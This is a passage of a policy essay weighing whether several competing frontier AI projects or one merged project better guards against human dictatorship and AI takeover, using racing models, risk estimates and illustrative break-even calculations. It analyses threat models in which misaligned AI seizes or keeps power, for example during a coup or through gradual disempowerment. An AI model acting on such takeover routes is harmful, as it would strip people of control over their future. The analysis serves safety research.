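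A weak project is not always worth saving, even when few projects remain. A company short of money may neglect security or release a poorly tested model to attract investors. If it survives on public loans, it also has good reason not to offend the government. It would add to the number of frontier projects but do little to restrain the leading project or the state.

If a government wants a lagging project only for auditing or ordinary public software, it could pay for that work directly, for much less than it would cost to keep a failing company at the frontier.

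### Which of these measures would speed up the race?

Measures that keep more projects in the race tend to make it faster, at least in the models that Armstrong and Gan describe. Some measures, however, could slow it down.

| Measure | Likely effect on the race | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to computing | Faster | Followers can threaten the leader sooner |
| Blocking mergers between frontier projects | Faster than if they merged | More companies compete for the same prize |
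| Publicly funded research commons | Uncertain | Published methods help followers, but also shrink the advantage of secret research |
| Making investors sell stakes in rivals | Faster | Owners lose less when a rival fails |
| Public payment for small developers' audits | Little change | Costs fall only for companies far behind the leader |
| Minimum shares of government contracts | Slightly slower | Losing a round costs a company less |
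| Selling every model used internally | Slower for the leader, perhaps faster for followers | A secret head start is worth less, but rivals can learn from the model |

Shared ownership may make rival companies more careful. In the 2013 racing model, when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, safety rises as enmity between them falls. If each company received a fifth of the benefit from a rival's success, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.8 and the companies would take 25% more precautions. Google's stake in Anthropic may make Google slightly more willing to lose to Anthropic. This effect is mostly one-way because Anthropic does not own a similar share of Google.

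Cotra's sale rule could reduce the pressure to race more than the others would. In Gan's formula for three projects, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3% threshold for accepting a month's delay. If the rule halved the value of a head start, the threshold would fall to 4.5%. Three companies would then race slightly less hard than two do without the rule, and the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to a little below 53%. Nobody knows whether the rule would have that large an effect. A company could still gain a great deal by being the first to reach each new capability, even if it had to sell the result the same day.

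## When does having several projects help, and when does it backfire?

Keeping several projects going is worthwhile only if it makes catastrophe less likely overall. Whether it does depends mostly on how fast takeoff is, how hard it is to align very capable AI, who is trying to seize power, and whether AI makes attack easier than defence.

In a favourable case, three companies are a few months apart, takeoff lasts several years, careful developers can align their systems, and defenders can stop most attacks. If the head of one company wants to rule the country, having several projects helps because his rivals know enough to expose him, have already sold strong AI to the people he would need to overpower, and have time to catch up with whatever he builds next.

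### Changing one condition at a time

A takeoff of a few months would remove most of the protection that rival projects provide, because a small lead could compound into an overwhelming one. In that case, competition would have made every project hurry, and the rivals would then be too weak to check the leader. To limit the damage, Forethought suggested requiring the leading project to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model. Effective computing counts better training methods as if they were extra chips.

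This rule limits the lead in capability, so it would keep working as research sped up. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a project with a fixed stock of chips needs about fifteen months to get ten times ahead of its own old models. If progress were ten times as fast, it would need less than seven weeks, so it would have to sell models that were under two months old. But more companies would then hold nearly up-to-date weights, and a thief could steal them from whichever company guarded them worst.

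Whether several projects help depends partly on how hard alignment is, because a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys him. If nobody can align very capable systems, someone who orders his AI to take over the country may find that it takes over for itself. Extra projects would then make everyone hurry and create more chances for an uncontrolled system, while protecting against a human takeover that had become much less likely. If alignment is easy, hurrying does less harm and ambitious people are the main threat, so several projects are more useful. If alignment is very hard, merging the projects doesn't solve the problem unless the merged project also goes more slowly, and with everyone's chips it might reach the dangerous stage sooner.

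If AI makes attack much easier than defence, one stolen or misaligned system might be enough for a catastrophe. Stead and Hobbs also list an AI advantage for aggressors among the ways someone could seize power. Few people would want more countries to have nuclear weapons just to spread power more evenly. But nuclear rivals can deter one another even when neither can defend itself, because each can retaliate. A government that bought its AI from the second-best project might deter the leader in the same way, if its forces could survive a first strike. Deterrence requires an identifiable attacker with something to lose, so it would not stop an anonymous thief and might not stop a misaligned system.

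| Case | Effect of having several projects instead of one | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The favourable case | Helps | Rivals can expose the company's head, arm his targets and catch up |
| Takeoff lasts only months | Mostly fails | The lead outgrows the rivals before they can respond |
| Alignment is very hard | Harms | Haste and extra attempts make AI takeover more likely |
| A head of government seeks power | Mostly fails | He can command every company in the country |
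| A foreign autocrat seeks power | Could help or harm | Competition may keep the country ahead, but gives his spies more targets |
| Attack is much easier than defence | Probably harms | One theft or one misaligned system may be enough |
| Fast takeoff and very hard alignment | Harms | Projects hurry through the stage where they most need caution |
| Slow takeoff, hard alignment and strong defences | May help | Other projects can contain early failures and learn from them |
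| Slow takeoff, easy alignment and weak defences | Harms if security is poor | Thieves and terrorists become the main danger |
| Fast takeoff, easy alignment and an ambitious company head | Fails unless he has to share his models | Nobody else can match his AI, and it does what he wants |

The conditions also affect one another. A company that can trust its AI systems can check their work less carefully and so automate its research sooner. Easy alignment might therefore lead to a fast takeoff. That would weaken pluralism as a safeguard, because rivals would be least able to keep up when human ambition was the main danger.

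### How likely is a human takeover?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably carry out the intentions of whoever controls them. A group has control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it from power, or if it sets the goals of the AI systems that run everything and then steps back.

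Torges considers domination by the leaders of the most advanced autocracy, the most advanced democracy and the frontier companies, acting alone or together. One of the two most likely routes, at 2% to 10%, is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. It could do this through theft, sabotage, a different technical approach, faster adoption by its army, or greater investment. Torges thinks autocracies have better prospects if superintelligence is far off, because they tend to save more and regulate less, and their industrial capacity would have time to matter.

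The other large route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Most of the 23% involves a head of government, while routes led by company heads add up to only about 8%. Torges rates the company-led routes lower mainly because a government can notice when a domestic company is gaining too much power and step in.

These figures are rough. Torges set a range for each route using intuition and a simple model, whose inputs were also guesses, and then added up the middles of the ranges. Routes he left out might bring the total to 25%. Nearly all the estimates also assume a 70% chance that one country could gain enough of an edge to defeat everyone else, and would halve if that chance were 35%.

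Other researchers' guesses vary widely. In October 2025, Alex Kastner of the AI Futures Project reported that the team's estimates ranged from 2% to 20% for the chance that a company's chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if people avoid an AI takeover. Someone whose estimate is near 20% has much more reason to want several companies than someone whose estimate is near 2%. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours guide, Rose Hadshar notes that researchers also disagree about whether company heads or heads of state are the main danger.

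### Which routes would several companies block?

| Route to control | What several companies could do about it |
|---|---|
| A company head acts alone | A good deal, while they stay close behind |
| A head of government uses AI that obeys him | Little, though he has more companies to win over |
| A head of government allies with one company | Something, if the others keep their chips and customers |
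| A foreign autocracy overtakes the democracies | Little directly, though competition may produce more new ideas |
| The leaders of the most powerful states make a deal | Almost nothing, since each leader can command the companies at home |

If rival companies became a perfect check on company heads and did nothing else, Torges's total would fall from 23% to 15%. Rivals might already be preventing more than this. Torges starts from present conditions, with several companies close together, so the 8% risk from company heads presumably already reflects any restraint that rivals provide. A merger might lower that 8%, because only one company head would remain and the government would watch him closely. But it would probably make an alliance between him and the head of government more likely.

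#### A president and the leading company

In such an alliance, the company would provide AI that could replace reluctant soldiers and officials, and the president would provide the army, legal authority and protection from investigation. The alliance would also remove what Torges sees as the main obstacle for a company head, which is the government itself.

A president planning a coup with one AI company could weaken its competitors before anyone recognised the plot. He could send new chips to his partner, give it the largest contracts, and order its competitors to withdraw models on safety grounds. The American government used export controls and a supply chain label against Anthropic in 2026, and a president could use the same tools to help a favoured company. Each step might look like ordinary policy, and some might be justified.

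More companies would also give the president more potential partners. Suppose each company head has an independent 20% chance of agreeing. The president finds a partner 20% of the time with one company and 49% of the time with three. But the first company he asks still has an 80% chance of refusing, so with three companies there is a 29% chance that he finds a partner only after at least one other company has learned of the plan.

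A company that had refused could warn legislators, judges and generals. Its warning would be more useful if they already had its AI and could keep using it without the president's permission. This is a reason to guarantee several suppliers a minimum share of government contracts, and to avoid letting a single office decide who gets scarce chips.

Cotra proposes a safeguard that would also apply to the president's partner. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. A third party would check compliance. This could stop an alliance even if the partner was far ahead of every rival, unless the president could first change the law or the checkers. A single project could also adopt this safeguard.

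### A break-even calculation

The protection against dictatorship may come at the price of a greater risk of AI takeover. An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that moving from one project to three cuts the chance of a human dictatorship from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of AI takeover from 15% to 18%. Suppose also that AI takeover loses the whole value of the future, and that a dictatorship loses a share D of it. The expected loss is then:

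- 0.15 + 0.10D with one project;
- 0.18 + 0.06D with three.

Three projects are better only if 0.04D is greater than 0.03, which means a dictatorship would have to lose more than three quarters of the future's value (D > 0.75).

| Share of the future's value that a dictatorship loses | Expected loss with one project | Expected loss with three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
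| 75% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 25.0% | 24.0% |

In general, having several projects helps only if D is more than the rise in the chance of AI takeover divided by the fall in the chance of dictatorship. If a fast takeoff made rivals so weak that three projects cut the chance of dictatorship only to 8%, D would have to exceed 150%, which is impossible.

Harder alignment makes AI takeover more likely and dictatorship less likely. Suppose that having three projects instead of one raises the risk of takeover by a fifth, whatever that risk is, and that the chance of dictatorship in futures without a takeover stays at the example's figures of about 11.8% with one project and 7.3% with three. If the risk of takeover with one project is only 2%, three projects are better whenever a dictatorship loses more than about 9% of the future's value. If that risk is above about 19%, one project is better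 even if a dictatorship loses all of the future's value.

Prominent estimates fall on both sides of that line. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) lists several cited in September, including 10% from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei. These are odds of AI catastrophe in general, so they do not exactly fit the example. Gunitsky warns that they express personal confidence and create an illusion of precision, because there are no past cases from which to calculate real odds. The answer in the example depends on a difference of three percentage points between one project and three, which nobody can measure.

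The calculation also leaves out losses of control that nobody plans. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments could replace people with AI one job at a time, because any that refused would lose to rivals that adopted it. Once economies and states no longer needed people, voting and consumer choice could stop influencing them. Torges excludes such cases because nobody deliberately seizes power in them.

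Competition between AI projects might speed up this process by making AI workers cheaper sooner. If having three projects added two percentage points to the chance of losing everything this way, that would bring the extra risk to five points, while the risk of dictatorship would fall by at most four. Three projects would then be worse than one, however bad a dictatorship was. But merging the projects might not help much, because the companies and countries that use AI would still compete with one another.

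### Is a human dictator much better than an AI takeover?

Readers of Forethought's report on coups disputed how bad human takeover would be compared with AI takeover. One commenter considered the possibility that it would be a tenth as bad. With D at 10%, three projects are clearly worse in the example above. The argument for such a low figure is that a human ruler would probably still care about some of the things other people care about, and might let most people live well.

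Hadshar reports a very different view in *New 80k problem profile*. Some people think it hardly matters whether a small group of humans or an AI rules, because most of the future's value is lost either way. If they are right, D would be close to 100%, and three projects would be slightly better.

One argument for a high figure is that the dictatorship might never end. 80,000 Hours expects people who gained this kind of power to entrench themselves, and AI could help them do so. Past dictatorships have fallen when a ruler died or his army turned on him, but an army of AI systems could keep enforcing the same orders. Another commenter on the coups report worried most about people outside the ruling country, given how little empathy people now show for citizens of starving or war-torn countries.

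Ethical views also affect the comparison. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may think an AI takeover that kills everyone is far worse than a dictatorship that most people survive. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, the comparison depends on what the dictator would do with that future. A dictator who wanted nearly all of it for himself might waste almost as much as an AI would.

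#### Could one takeover prevent the other?

The commenter who considered the one-tenth figure also pointed out that a dictator might end the race between AI developers and so prevent an AI takeover. If dictatorship reduced the future's value by 10%, and people otherwise faced more than a 10% chance of losing all of that value to AI, a dictatorship would be an improvement.

A reply in the same discussion challenged the idea that a coup would mostly replace futures in which AI takes over. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader would have to give AI systems great power with few humans to control them, which would give misaligned systems an excellent opportunity to keep it. If the systems handed the power back, alignment was probably going well, and without the coup there might have been no takeover of any kind. Another reply added that a dictator in one country would not end the race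 with other countries.

One participant argued that measures against human takeover usually reduce the risk of AI takeover too. Alignment audits and protection against tampering with model weights guard against both. Misaligned AI might also gain influence much as the Spanish conquistadors did, by helping greedy people increase their own power, so restraining such people would block that strategy. If the winner of a race could not dominate everyone else, each competitor would have less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing.

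The same participant treated centralisation as an exception, guessing that having only one project would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. Which outcome is worse therefore matters more for choosing the number of projects than for deciding on audits or security, which are worth having either way.

### Keep several now and merge later?

Governments could keep several projects for now and merge them when AI becomes more dangerous. While failures are survivable, companies can try different methods and expose one another's faults. Once a single mistake could be fatal, one slower, more careful project might be better. But that is also when sole control would be most dangerous. A merger just before takeoff would give one organisation all the projects' chips and best models, and leave it with no domestic rival.

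Merging AI projects is probably easier than splitting them up again. Splitting a merged project would be technically simple, since engineers could copy the weights and divide the chips. But the project's leaders and the officials who controlled it would have to agree to the split or be forced into it, and by then they might be stronger than anyone who wanted to force them.

This is an argument for waiting, if people will learn more before they have to choose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one project and several are equally likely to turn out better, that being stuck with the wrong arrangement costs 10 units, and that people will know which is better in two years. If they merge now and regret it, they have a 20% chance of undoing it. If they wait and then want to merge, they have an 80% chance of doing so in time. The expected losses are:

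- 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 units if they merge now;
- 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 unit if they wait.

Waiting is therefore better unless the delay itself loses more than 3 units. But if takeoff might come so soon that people had only a 20% chance of merging in time, waiting would lose its advantage. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Waiting can also do permanent damage, since nobody can recall stolen weights or reverse an AI takeover.

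Some people want to merge the projects early because they think a merger is inevitable and want to plan it well. Forethought accepted that an early, well-designed merger would be better if one had to happen eventually, but doubted that it had to. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. For example, if each project costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two can make a profit. A government worried about national security could also work with several companies through contracts and partnerships.

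#### Slowing down at the last moment

A late agreement to slow down would avoid some of the dangers of a late merger. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a fallback in case governments fail to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take misalignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless competitor allowed. They would use that time for alignment research, with help from nearly superintelligent AI, and release their systems just before the competitor caught up.

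Having the leading projects use their lead to pause conflicts with keeping many projects level. Two careful companies that are six months ahead of every careless one can pause for six months, but they can pause for only two if a careless company is two months behind. That company may still be a useful check on them in other ways. Pluralism therefore reduces safety less if all the projects near the front are willing to join a pause.

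Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan relies on a supposedly good group getting ahead first. He thinks this is no different from openly trying to dominate others, since in both cases a group decides that it is good and speeds up to beat everyone else. The plan does include a pause, but it works better the further ahead the careful companies are, and outsiders would have to trust those companies to stop at the right moment. rahulxyz doubts that the companies would stop, noting that AI companies kept releasing stronger models after their leaders endorsed pacing.

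#### Who would decide?

In the United States, a president could try to use emergency powers to force the AI companies to merge, Congress could order a merger, or the companies' boards could agree to one. The president and the head of the leading company would be poor judges of when to merge, because either might end up in control of the merged project. Congress would have less to gain, but it might not pass a law in time if takeoff were fast.

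Forethought also points out that a good outcome probably depends on the government doing its job well, whether it manages one project or regulates several. A government that could safely run a merged project could probably also make several companies behave responsibly, so it would have less need to merge them. If it couldn't regulate several companies, it would be dangerous to give it control of the only project.

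Congress could reduce the need for a hurried decision by setting conditions in advance. A law could forbid a merger until independent evaluators confirmed that AI had reached a stated level of capability and Congress had approved the merger. Each company could keep ownership of its chips and a secure copy of its model weights. The merger could expire after a year unless Congress renewed it, and the companies would then separate, provided the courts could still enforce the law against whoever ran the merged project.
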